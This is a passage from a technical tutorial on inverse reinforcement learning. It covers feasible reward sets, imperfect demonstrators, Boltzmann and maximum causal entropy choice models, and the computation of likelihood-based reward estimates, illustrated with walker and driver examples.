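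One mistake by the demonstrator can ruin the feasible set, and all of these rules inherit that weakness. Suppose the driver takes the main road on 99 icy evenings and, distracted, takes the lane on the hundredth. A perfectly optimal driver would do this only if the two roads were equally good. In the three-state version this forces $r(\text{home}) = r(\text{stuck})$, so the learner infers from a single slip that the driver doesn't mind being stuck. More data makes this worse. Someone who errs on 1% of choices has a 37% chance of making 100 choices without a mistake, but less than a 1% chance of making 500 without one. Each slip can force another tie, until few reward functions other than constant ones are left.

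Zhu and colleagues warn that the original method is likely to return zero everywhere when a demonstrator's actions conflict. Outright mistakes aren't the only cause. Their example is a simulated snake that chases a reward around a 48-by-48 grid. Once the snake reaches the reward, a new one appears somewhere else, so the snake may cross the same square leftwards at one time and rightwards at another. No fixed reward for each square explains both moves except as a tie. Zhu and colleagues split the record wherever the target moves and infer a separate reward function for each stretch, which works if the learner knows where to split. (In their test, it did.)

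Another remedy is to allow violations but penalize them. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a version where the demonstrated action should beat each alternative by one unit, but the learner incurs a penalty if it falls short. A few bad choices then no longer force a tie. However, the answer depends on the size of the penalty, which the assumption of perfect optimality does not determine.

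### Reporting the whole set

The learner can report every reward function that makes the demonstrator's behavior optimal, called the feasible set, instead of choosing one. According to *Offline Inverse RL* (2024), this set was implicit in Ng and Russell's paper, and Metelli and co-authors defined it explicitly in 2021. Reporting the whole set postpones the choice until someone has a reason to prefer one reward function, and it avoids presenting an arbitrary choice as a finding.

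The set still has to come from data, because the learner rarely knows the transition probabilities exactly. Metelli and colleagues work out how many observations this takes. They count an estimated set as accurate to within $\epsilon$ if every reward function in either set has a counterpart in the other that differs by at most $\epsilon$ in every state and action. The learner may try any action in any state and see where it leads. For a problem with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the hardest cases need a number of samples of the order of

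$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of failure. Sampling every action in every state equally often comes close to this limit, so cleverer sampling can't help much in the worst case. With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, rewards between −1 and 1, an accuracy of 0.1 and 97% confidence, their lower bound comes to about 6.8 million samples. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, it falls to about 680,000. These samples go entirely on learning how the environment works, since the bound assumes that the learner already knows the demonstrator's policy.

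Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities cause only small errors in the set of possible reward functions, as long as the reward can depend freely on the state, action and time step. Metelli and colleagues show that this no longer holds under some popular restrictions, such as requiring the reward to depend only on the state. For example, suppose a car gets stuck 10% of the time on the main road and 10.1% of the time in the lane. Under that restriction, a driver who takes the main road must like being home at least as much as being stuck. But if the learner estimates 9.9% for the lane, the same choice implies that the driver likes being stuck at least as much as being home. If the reward could also depend on the action, a very slight liking for the main road would explain the choice under either estimate. Requiring a minimum margin is also fragile, because a small error can leave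 no reward function that meets it.

A learner that has only a fixed record and can't try other actions can't estimate the feasible set exactly, however long the record is. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) reviews an approach that estimates two other sets instead. The smaller one lies inside the feasible set and contains the reward functions that explain the behaviour whatever the unobserved transitions are. The larger one surrounds the feasible set and contains the reward functions that explain the behaviour for at least one possible set of unobserved transitions.

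### Taking the average

The reward functions in a feasible set may favour different behaviour in a new environment, so a robot needs a way to choose what to do. Lazzati and Metelli divide the existing methods into three groups. The first uses any feasible reward, with no guarantee that it is the right one. The second picks the policy whose worst loss over all the feasible rewards is smallest, which can be very cautious and hard to compute. The third minimises the average loss over the feasible rewards. Since the value of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards, this is the same as planning with the average reward function.

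The average depends on how one weights the reward functions in the set. A common choice is to treat all reward functions with entries between −1 and 1 as equally plausible. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this choice favors some policies, because they are optimal for a larger share of those reward functions than others. They instead limit the state values and the value lost by taking wrong actions, and scale the limits so that every deterministic policy is optimal for an equal share of the reward functions.

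The average reward function, or centroid, then has a very simple form, which the recipe for feasible rewards helps to explain. The state values $V$ are as often negative as positive, so they average out to zero. The costs $C$ of the actions not taken all average out to the same positive number. What remains is one reward for demonstrated actions and a lower one for everything else, and after shifting and rescaling these become

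$$\bar r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the demonstrator takes } a \text{ in } s \\ 0 & \text{if the demonstrator visits } s \text{ but takes another action} \end{cases}$$

In states the demonstrator never visits, the algorithm gives each of the $A$ actions a reward of $1/A$. The calculation no longer depends on the transition probabilities, so the learner only needs to see each state the demonstrator visits at least once. If there are 20 such states and the rarest appears in 5% of demonstrations, 120 demonstrations are enough to recover the centroid exactly with 95% confidence.

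A learner that plans with the centroid mostly copies the demonstrator. At the icy junction, the centroid assigns 1 to the main road and 0 to the lane, which is the "likes the main road" explanation again. The learner therefore stays on the main road even after the council grits the lane. Lazzati and Metelli see the same tendency in simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, where they moved the learner to a world in which the arrow actions worked in reverse. The resulting policy replayed the demonstrated actions as far as possible. For a softmax demonstrator, their centroid is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, the same reward function that makes unrestricted maximum likelihood equivalent to behaviour cloning. Averaging is reasonable if one knows nothing beyond the demonstrations, but it doesn't recover the preferences that would make IRL transfer better than copying.

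### Several imperfect demonstrators

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep the feasible set but drop perfect optimality. They assume several demonstrators who share one reward function, and a declared limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $d_k(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that demonstrator $k$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, so that $r \cdot d_k$ is the average reward per step. The feasible set contains every reward function for which

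$$\max_{d}\, r \cdot d \;-\; r \cdot d_k \;\le\; \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every demonstrator } k$$

The maximum is over all behaviour possible in the environment. Rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, which gives $\epsilon_k$ a fixed scale. Setting $\epsilon_k = 0$ restores the assumption that the demonstrator is perfectly optimal.

If we allow the walker to be slightly suboptimal, the walker can prefer one path to the other. Let $g$ be the reward of the dry path minus that of the muddy one. If $g$ is positive, taking the muddy path on two mornings in ten loses an average of $0.2g$ in reward per morning. If $g$ is negative, taking the dry path on the other eight loses an average of $0.8|g|$. Allowing an average loss of up to $\epsilon = 0.1$ lets $g$ lie anywhere between −0.125 and 0.5, whereas perfect optimality forced it to be zero. If $g$ were above 0.5, the loss from the muddy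 mornings would exceed $\epsilon$.

Each extra demonstrator adds another condition, so the set can only shrink. Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about how close it gets to the reward functions of an optimal demonstrator whom the learner never sees. Both assume that the declared limits are true. One applies when some demonstrator, or some mixture of them, behaves nearly optimally. The more surprising one needs no demonstrator who is close to optimal. Take a wrong reward function $\tilde r$, under which the truly optimal behaviour $d^*$ falls short by more than $\delta$. Suppose there is a reward function $r'$ for which $d^*$ is optimal, and a demonstrator $k$ who falls short under $r'$ by at least $\epsilon_k - \delta$. Then demonstrator $k$'s shortfall under $\tilde r$ is

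$$\underbrace{\max_d \tilde r \cdot d - \tilde r \cdot d^*}_{\text{more than } \delta} \;+\; \underbrace{(\tilde r - r') \cdot (d^* - d_k)}_{\text{positive by assumption}} \;+\; \underbrace{r' \cdot d^* - r' \cdot d_k}_{\text{at least } \epsilon_k - \delta}$$

The total exceeds $\epsilon_k$, so $\tilde r$ breaks demonstrator $k$'s limit and drops out of the set. If every wrong reward function breaks at least one demonstrator's limit in this way, only those within $\delta$ of correct remain. This requires the declared limits to be nearly exact as well as true, and it is hard to see how anyone would know them that precisely without already knowing the reward function.

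Kim and colleagues compare their method with a maximum entropy baseline, which fits one softmax model to all the demonstrators. They construct a case where many poor demonstrators outweigh a good one because the likelihood adds up everyone's choices. A poor demonstrator with a loose limit does no harm in their method, because it excludes no reward functions from the feasible set. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to likelihood because the baseline fixes each demonstrator's rationality coefficient in advance. A model that estimated these coefficients would give less weight to demonstrators whose choices were close to random.

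The gap also appears in experiments. In a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the truly optimal behaviour's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With the baseline, the shortfall fell only slightly, from 0.564 to 0.550.

Kim and colleagues' other experiment used arithmetic questions that require one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking powers. Each of five artificial demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers, then checked whether it scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. It did so 70% of the time on average with their method and 32% with the baseline. With their method, the figure rose from 64%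 with one demonstrator to 75% with all five.

Some of this advantage probably comes from extra information. Like the margin rules, the method has to pick one reward function from the set, which it does by maximising the gap between the demonstrators and some poor behaviour. Here the poor behaviour was an answer with "unknown" in place of every tool, so the method had an example of what to avoid. The baseline's data included "unknown" only as something the demonstrators often wrote. The experiment also doesn't test the limits, since Kim and colleagues set all of them to 0.1 instead of measuring how far each demonstrator fell short. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. A limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward function. For example, if the walker's real preference for the dry path is 0.3, any limit below 0.06 rules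 it out.

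## Assuming noisy choice

Under perfect optimality, one distracted evening in the lane was enough to make the learner conclude that the driver didn't mind getting stuck. The Boltzmann model avoids this by allowing worse actions, with costly ones rarer than cheap ones. The odds of action $a$ against action $b$ depend only on the gap in value between them:

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = e^{\beta\,[Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)]}$$

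If the driver takes the main road on 99 evenings and the lane on one, the odds in favor of the main road are 99 to 1, so the rationality coefficient $\beta$ times the gap is $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$.

Researchers justify this formula in three different ways. Some treat the worse choices as mistakes. Others treat them as good choices whose reasons the observer can't see. The third justification concerns only prediction and makes no claim about the demonstrator's thinking. All three lead to the same answer for the walker's ten journeys, but they can lead to different answers for longer problems and about whether fencing off the mud would make the walker better off.

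### Mistakes

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), assume that the demonstrator tries to maximise total reward but doesn't always succeed. They exclude demonstrators who take bad actions on purpose in order to explore, and those whose policy changes over time. They reason that the remaining demonstrators should be more likely to take higher-value actions, and that this tendency should be stronger the more the learner trusts the demonstrator's ability to choose, so on this reading $\beta$ measures skill. Their only reasons for using an exponential are that it has both properties and is easy to work with, and many other increasing functions would also qualify.

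The formula uses the ordinary optimal values, $Q^*$, which are calculated assuming the best action at every later step. A demonstrator in this model can therefore make a mistake now, but plans as if it will make none later.

Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated demonstrator had learned by trial and error and stopped before reaching the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither followed the Boltzmann formula, yet the method's estimates were closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm. This suggests that the formula can be useful even when it isn't exactly right, at least for nearly optimal demonstrators like these.

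### Reasons the observer can't see

Economists usually assume that the demonstrator makes no mistakes. In 1987 Rust extended Daniel McFadden's 1973 model of single choices to sequences of choices. Whenever the demonstrator reaches a state, each action $a$ carries an extra reward $\varepsilon(a)$, called a shock, which the demonstrator can see and the learner can't. The demonstrator takes the action with the largest total, $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$. If the walker were wearing boots, for example, the muddy path would have a larger shock.

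The softmax formula follows if the shocks are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, works through the algebra for $\beta = 1$. For general $\beta$, the probability that a shock is at most $x$ is

$$P(\varepsilon(a) \le x) = \exp\!\left(-e^{-(\beta x + c)}\right), \qquad c \approx 0.577$$

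The constant $c$ makes the average shock zero. The standard deviation is about $1.28/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ means small shocks.

Write $u = e^{-(\beta x + c)}$. Action $a$'s total is at most $x$ if its shock is at most $x - Q(s,a)$, which has probability $\exp(-u\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)})$. The shocks are independent, so the probability that every action's total is at most $x$ is the product of these terms:

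$$\prod_{a} \exp\!\left(-u\, e^{\beta Q(s,a)}\right) = \exp(-uS), \qquad S = \sum_{a} e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

To get the probability that $a$ wins, take the density of $a$'s total at each possible level, multiply by the probability that all the other totals are lower, and add up over the levels. In terms of $u$, this is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \int_0^\infty e^{\beta Q(s,a)}\, e^{-uS}\, du = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{S}$$

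This is the Boltzmann model.

The product also shows what it is worth to arrive in a state. A single action with value $V$ and one shock would have a total of at most $x$ with probability $\exp(-u\,e^{\beta V})$. The best of the available totals therefore behaves exactly like a single action whose value satisfies $e^{\beta V} = S$. Since shocks average zero, the expected value of the best total is

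$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{a} e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

If the demonstrator draws fresh shocks at every step, and the shocks don't affect where an action leads, then $V(s')$ is the value the demonstrator can expect on reaching the next state $s'$. An action's value is its reward plus the discounted average of $V(s')$, which completes the soft Bellman equation used earlier for the log-policy reward. The only difference from the ordinary Bellman equation is that the soft value $V(s)$ replaces the highest action value, and it is never lower than that value. At the icy junction, with action values of 6 and 5.3 and $\beta = 1$, the soft value is 6.40. The extra 0.40 comes from evenings when the shocks make the lane the better choice. With $\beta = 10$, the shocks are so small that the extra is less than 0.0001.

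Rawat and Rust acknowledge that both main assumptions are made for convenience. Normally distributed shocks would be just as natural, but they don't give a simple formula. Assuming fresh shocks at every step is also restrictive, because a walker who buys boots on Monday will probably still have them on Tuesday.

### The least committed prediction

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, derive the same model without assuming mistakes or shocks. They look for the most random policy that matches the demonstrator's feature totals, and use a weight in the vector $\theta$ to penalise a mismatch in each total. For given weights, the policy maximises expected $\theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$ plus entropy, where $\phi(s,a)$ lists the features of action $a$ in state $s$. The weights therefore act as a reward function that is linear in the features.

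In a single state, the problem is to choose probabilities $q(a)$ that maximise

$$\sum_a q(a)\,Q(s,a) - \sum_a q(a) \log q(a)$$

while adding up to 1. Setting the slope for each action to zero gives $Q(s,a) - \log q(a) - 1 = \eta$, with the same constant $\eta$ for every action. So $q(a)$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, and the maximum is $\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. This is the softmax policy and the soft value with $\beta = 1$. Kang proves that the two derivations give the same values and the same policy for any reward function, so no record of states and actions could tell them apart. The entropy takes the place of the shocks. People tend to take an action when its shock is high, and the average shock on an action when they take it turns out to be exactly $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$.

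"Causal" means that the entropy counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices, given what has happened so far. An earlier version from 2008 measured the randomness of whole trajectories, including the environment's randomness. Gleave and Toyer show that this makes the modelled demonstrator risk-seeking when outcomes are uncertain. For example, the demonstrator might choose between a sure reward of 0 and a gamble that pays 3 or −3 with equal chance. The earlier version weights each outcome by its chance times the exponential of its reward, so it gives the gamble a probability of 91%, because $e^3$ is so large. With soft values, both options are worth 0, so each has a probability of one half.

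One reason to prefer the most random policy is that it does best in the worst case, as Ziebart and colleagues prove. They score predictions by log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. In the earlier example with two dry paths, the maximum entropy forecast (20% for the mud and 40% for each dry path) has a log loss of 1.05 no matter how the walker divides his time between the dry paths. A forecast of 20%, 60% and 20% would do better if he favoured the first dry path, but its loss would be 1.61 if the second was the only dry path he used.

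They also tested the method on a simulated helicopter. They added noise to a controller that was good at hovering and recorded five 100-step flights. No cost function made these noisy flights optimal, and a controller trained on them with a margin method performed badly. The controller trained with maximum causal entropy hovered at least as well as the demonstrations under the original cost function. Their theory guarantees this for quadratic costs like the ones they used, provided the feature totals match.

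### What ten journeys determine

Under any of the three justifications, the best fit to the walker's ten journeys puts the odds at 4 to 1, so

$$\beta\,(r_{\text{dry}} - r_{\text{muddy}}) = \ln 4 \approx 1.386$$

The data determine only this product. The earlier estimate of 1.39 for the difference in rewards was for $\beta = 1$, but 2.77 fits equally well with $\beta = 0.5$, and so does 0.14 with $\beta = 10$. Observing more mornings would help estimate the product more precisely but wouldn't separate its factors. Longer problems wouldn't separate them either, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ doubles all the values and leaves the policy unchanged. The learner therefore has to assume a value for $\beta$ or fix the scale of the rewards in some other way.

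For many purposes the choice is harmless. The product is enough to predict the same walker's choices among new paths, as long as his $\beta$ stays the same, and to work out which path is best for him. But we can't use it alone to compare different people's rewards. If a second walker takes the dry path only 60% of the time, she may mind the mud less, or she may mind it just as much but be more careless or have more reasons that the observer can't see.

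A reward on a known scale, such as money, would let us determine $\beta$ and the walker's reward separately. Suppose the farmer charges £1 to use the dry path, and the first walker then chooses each path half the time. Avoiding the mud is therefore worth £1 to him, and $\beta$ is 1.386 per pound.

### Why feature totals have to match

When the reward is linear in the features, $r(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$, the likelihood peaks where the model's feature totals match the observed ones. To see why, take $\beta = 1$, so that $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Differentiating the soft Bellman equation with respect to $\theta$ gives

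$$\nabla Q(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\nabla V(s'), \qquad \nabla V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \nabla Q(s,a)$$

These are the equations for an ordinary expected total, with features in place of rewards. So $\nabla V(s)$ is the discounted feature total that the model expects from state $s$ onwards; call it $F(s)$. Each observed choice then contributes

$$\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = \phi(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[F(s_{t+1})] - F(s_t)$$

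Now add up the steps of a demonstration, with weight $\gamma^t$ on step $t$. If the next states that actually occurred are typical of the transition probabilities, $F(s_{t+1})$ can replace its expectation. It then cancels against the $-F(s_{t+1})$ from the following step. Only the features and the very first $F$ survive:

$$\nabla \log L = \underbrace{\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{observed total}} - \underbrace{F(s_0)}_{\text{expected total}}$$

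If the demonstrator encounters a feature less often than the model predicts, the slope is negative and the learner lowers that feature's weight. Suppose the only feature in the walker's case is a muddy crossing, and the walker makes 2 crossings in ten mornings. With a weight of 0, the model predicts 5 crossings, so the slope is 2 − 5 = −3. With a weight of −1, it predicts 2.69 and the slope is −0.69. With a weight of −1.386, it predicts 2 and the slope is zero.

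Replacing an expectation with what actually happened can mislead when there are few demonstrations. Suppose two drivers each take the lane ten times, and one never gets stuck while the other gets stuck three times. If each record ends once the car is home or stuck, the drivers made identical choices, so any given reward function has the same likelihood for both drivers. But their feature totals differ, and a learner that only matched totals would conclude that the lucky driver minds getting stuck more.

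Rust's estimation method leads to the same slope. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that Rust's method and maximum causal entropy solve the same problem when rewards are linear. The cancellation depends on soft values, though. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the demonstrator plans as if it will behave optimally from the next step on, but its predicted choices at that step are noisy, so the terms don't cancel.

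### One path against three

Suppose a walker comes to a fork. The left branch has one path to the village, and the right branch soon divides into three. Each of the four paths has a total reward of 0, with no discounting.

With ordinary values, each branch is worth 0, because the best path on either side is worth 0. The walker goes left with probability 1/2 and takes each of the three paths on the right with probability 1/6. With soft values and $\beta = 1$, the left branch is still worth 0, but the right branch is worth $\log(e^0 + e^0 + e^0) = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The walker then goes right with probability 3/4 and takes each of the four paths with probability 1/4.

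The two models therefore infer different rewards from the same behaviour. Suppose a walker goes left half the time. Under ordinary values, all the paths may be equally good, whereas under soft values the left path must be better by 1.10. With a smaller advantage, the walker would go right more often, because there are three paths on that side.

Rawat and Rust criticise the ordinary version for label bias, meaning that it gives equally good paths different probabilities just because of where the junctions are. They also call soft values the internally consistent choice, because these values take account of future shocks. That is right if the shocks are real rewards, but not if they are mistakes. Neither model describes people who plan for their own mistakes. Someone who expects to slip later should avoid a cliff path with a fatal wrong turning, but adding an option never lowers a soft value,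 however bad the option is.

Whether three paths should get three times the weight of one depends on how different they are. If one is shady, one passes a friend's house and one has blackberries, the walker has three chances of finding a reason to go right, and the soft value correctly counts all three. If they are just the two sides and the middle of one wide track, anything that makes one attractive makes the others attractive too, so the shocks are not independent and the soft value counts the same reason three times.

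Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, raise this objection to a Boltzmann model of whole trajectories, in which each trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Gleave and Toyer show that soft values lead to the same model when every action has a certain outcome, so the objection also applies to soft values in that case. The
problem is an old one with Luce's choice axiom, the rule behind the formula. Psychologists designed the axiom for a few clearly distinct options, but a robot arm can reach a cup in endlessly many ways, most of them nearly identical to others.

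Their repair divides each trajectory's weight by the amount of company it has:

$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} \text{sim}(\xi, \xi')}$$

Here $R(\xi)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\xi$, and two trajectories are less similar the further apart their features are. If the three paths on the right count as identical and completely unlike the one on the left, the weight of each right-hand path is divided by 3, and the left path's probability goes back up to one half.

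Bobu and colleagues tested this online by showing people routes around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% of people chose the left. Other participants also saw two more routes on the right, similar to the first one there. The Boltzmann model predicted that the left's share would fall to 23%, and the repaired model predicted no change. The observed share was 41%. This is clear evidence against treating the three routes on the right as independent options, but the second group had only 37 people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 57%. The results are therefore compatible with a group of similar routes attracting somewhat more people than a single route would.

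In simulations, each model recovered rewards better when it had also generated the demonstrations, so the repair helps only if people really do choose that way. Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a robot arm as it carried a mug. The learner couldn't consider every possible motion, so it compared each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. In a task where the mug had to stay away from a laptop, the repaired model gave more consistent answers from one sample to the next when it had a single demonstration and 100 alternatives or fewer. When they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the ordinary Boltzmann model was the more consistent one. (They had no way to check which was more accurate, since nobody knows the participants' true rewards.)

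The fix also requires an assumption about which features make trajectories similar. Two routes may match on all of the robot's features but seem quite different to a person who knows that one passes the neighbour's dog.

### Should someone fence off the mud?

The three justifications differ most in what the recovered reward means for the walker's welfare. Suppose $\beta = 1$, the muddy path has reward 0, the dry path has reward 1.386, and the farmer is considering fencing off the muddy path for the walker's own good.

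If the muddy mornings were mistakes, the fence helps. The walker currently gets 1.386 on eight mornings in ten and 0 on the other two, an average of 1.11. With the fence he would get 1.386 every morning.

If he had reasons that the farmer couldn't see, the fence makes him worse off. Without the fence, his average payoff is the soft value, $\ln(e^{1.386} + e^0) = \ln 5 \approx 1.61$, and the fence would reduce it to 1.386. He crosses the mud only when something makes that the better choice, and on those mornings he does just as well, on average, as on the others. The shock in favour of the path he takes averages 1.61 when he takes the muddy one and 0.22 when he takes the dry one. Adding the path's own value gives an average total of 1.61 in both cases.

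The maximum entropy argument doesn't settle the question. Ziebart and colleagues say that their utilities "should be interpreted as potentials" for inferring probabilities, that is, as numbers that produce a good forecast. The only conclusion about welfare that follows is that if what the walker cares about really is a weighted sum of the chosen features, any policy with the same feature totals is as good for him as his own behaviour. The fence changes those totals, so this conclusion doesn't apply to it.

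If we read the entropy term as something the demonstrator really enjoys, the fence leaves him 0.22 worse off, just as it does with shocks. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about randomness for its own sake. They point to Matejka and McKay (2015), who derive the softmax formula for a single choice by assuming that it takes effort to learn about one's options. If the walker ends up in the mud because he hasn't learned how deep it is, a sign at the gate giving the depth might help him more than a fence.

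Researchers don't always distinguish these readings. Gleave and Toyer describe the entropy bonus as a way to model suboptimal actions as random mistakes, but by Kang's equivalence the same equations also describe someone who never makes a mistake. The walker's record can't show which reading is correct, because all of them assign the same likelihood to his choices at the gate over the ten journeys. It would be more informative to stop him on his way to the mud, point out the dry path, and see whether he turns back.

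## Computing the most likely reward

Finding the walker's most likely rewards took one line of algebra, because each journey ended after a single choice. In a longer problem, the value of an action depends on everything the demonstrator might do afterwards. To compute the likelihood of a candidate reward function, the learner has to work out how someone with those rewards would plan, and it has to repeat this for each candidate. This planning takes most of the computing time.

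### A search with a planning problem inside it

The standard method has an outer loop that adjusts the reward and an inner loop that solves the planning problem. Economists call Rust's version the nested fixed point algorithm, and maximum causal entropy IRL has the same structure. With $\beta = 1$ and a linear reward $r(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$, the steps are as follows.

1. Pick starting weights $\theta$. Because the reward is linear, the search covers only one number per feature.
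2. Solve the soft Bellman equation for these rewards. Start from any guess at $Q$ and keep replacing it with
$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s',a')}$$
until it stops changing. This requires known transition probabilities and a finite list of states. The softmax model supplies the logarithm in closed form.
3. Convert the values into a policy with the softmax formula, which is again a closed form.
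4. Follow that policy forward from the starting states to get its expected feature totals. This step also relies on known transitions and finite states.
5. Subtract these totals from the demonstrator's and move the weights a little in the direction of the difference. For a linear reward, the difference is the slope of the log likelihood.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new weights, and stop when the slope is close to zero.

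Step 2 takes the most computation. According to Rawat and Rust, one sweep takes on the order of $|A||S|^2$ operations, for $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ states. If the state is a position and a speed, each with 100 possible levels, and there are four actions, then there are 10,000 states and each sweep takes about 400 million operations. Each sweep shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ it takes nearly 700 sweeps to make the error a thousand times smaller. That is about 275 billion operations for each candidate reward function, though far fewer are needed if each action can lead to only a few states. Newton's method needs only a few rounds, but each takes on the order of $|S|^3$ operations, which is a trillion here. Adding a third variable with 100 levels would multiply the operations per sweep by 10,000.

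One alternative is to treat the values as extra unknowns. Su and Judd (2012) maximise the likelihood over $\theta$ and $Q$ together, with the soft Bellman equation as a constraint, so the values only have to satisfy the equation at the end. They reported that this was much faster than the nested method. Rawat and Rust attribute the difference to the slow sweeps used by the nested version in the comparison, and say that the two methods take about as long when the nested one uses Newton's method. For problems with too many states to list, Luo and Sang (2024) replace the table of values with a flexible function and penalise violations of the Bellman equation instead of forbidding them.

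### Grids and sailing boats

The algorithm that goes by the name of maximum likelihood IRL comes from *Apprenticeship Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011), and Vroman's thesis describes it in more detail. It follows the nested procedure with one change. The value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by how often the demonstrator would choose each action:

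$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)$$

At the icy junction with $\beta = 1$, this gives 5.77, compared with 6 for ordinary values and 6.40 for soft ones. Unlike those two, this average describes a demonstrator that plans for its own mistakes. The sweeps in step 2 always converge with soft values, but Vroman could not say whether they always converge with this average, and ran a fixed number of them instead.

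Vroman compared seven methods on a 16-by-16 grid divided into 16 square regions, each with its own reward. Each move had a 30% chance of going astray, and the simulated demonstrator was optimal. Given enough demonstrations, maximum likelihood IRL earned more reward than every other method except policy matching, which minimises the squared difference between predicted and observed action probabilities. Maximum causal entropy did worse because it gave the highest weight to the second-best region. This is surprising because the method also maximises a likelihood when rewards are linear. However, it ran for only 100 iterations while the others ran for 1,000, so it may not have converged.

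The number of iterations also partly determines the answer, because an optimal demonstrator never takes a worse action, so scaling up the weights usually keeps improving the fit. Vroman tried several numbers of iterations and kept the one that gave the best results.

Ratia and colleagues ran a harder test in which a sailing boat has to reach a goal quickly while the wind shifts. Sailing into the wind carries a penalty of 100,000, and the other five features carry penalties between 1 and 4. From 5,120 demonstrations, maximum likelihood produced a policy that scored −11.76, the same as the demonstrator. Policy matching scored between −416 and −2,035, depending on how they computed the slope, even though its policies matched the demonstrator's action in 91 to 94% of states, almost as often as maximum likelihood's did. A few moves into the wind caused most of the drop in score, so the share of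 matching actions is a poor guide to a learned policy's quality.

Two approximations also made the slope faster to compute. The model uses ordinary optimal values, whose slope depends on how the best policy shifts as the rewards change. The first approximation assumes that a small change in the rewards doesn't change the best policy, which cut the running time from 332 seconds to 53. This is quite safe in a finite problem, where the best policy changes only at particular boundaries between reward functions. The second, cruder approximation looked just one step ahead and took 35 seconds. Neither changed maximum likelihood's score, but the second is harder to justify for tasks where an action's consequences arrive much later.

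### False peaks

Gradient ascent on the likelihood stops where the gradient is zero, which might be at a local maximum lower than the global one. Whether the likelihood has such local maxima depends on the reward class and the demonstrator model.

With soft values and linear rewards, there are none. The cancellation that gives the feature-matching slope also applies to the discounted log likelihood itself:

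$$\log L(\theta) = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \theta \cdot \phi(s_t,a_t) \;-\; V_\theta(s_0)$$

The first term is a straight line in $\theta$. The soft value $V_\theta(s_0)$ is convex (it curves upwards) because it is built from averages and logarithms of sums of exponentials, which preserve convexity. A straight line minus a convex function is concave, so any point with zero slope is a global maximum. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same conclusion by proving that this problem is the dual of maximum causal entropy. The formula is exact when each action has only one possible outcome or the data are unlimited. With a short record from a random environment, it is only approximate, and the likelihood of the choices alone could have small local maxima. A concave function can also have a flat top, so more than one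 value of $\theta$ may reach the maximum.

A non-linear reward can create false peaks in the likelihood, even for the ten journeys. Suppose the dry path's advantage over the muddy one is $(w^3 - 3w)/2$, where $w$ is a single parameter. The best fit requires an advantage of 1.386, which occurs at $w \approx 2.08$. A program that starts at $w = 0$ and climbs the likelihood will instead decrease $w$ and stop at $w = -1$, where the advantage is 1 and any small change in $w$ lowers the likelihood. It therefore reports a maximum of 0.0059, although the true maximum is 0.0067. Neural networks have many more parameters, and there is no general guarantee that a program fitting one will avoid false peaks.

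Ordinary optimal values and Vroman's averages don't produce the cancellation, so linear rewards alone don't rule out false peaks for those models. Starting the search from several points is a sensible precaution.

### Getting values from choices

In 1993 the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid repeated planning. The learner can get the demonstrator's later behavior from the data instead of working it out.

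Suppose a walk has two gates. At each gate the walker can carry on or turn back, which ends the walk and has a known reward of 0. Carrying on from the second gate leads to a hilltop, where the walk also ends. He carries on from the first gate half the time and from the second 80% of the time, and $\gamma = 0.9$.

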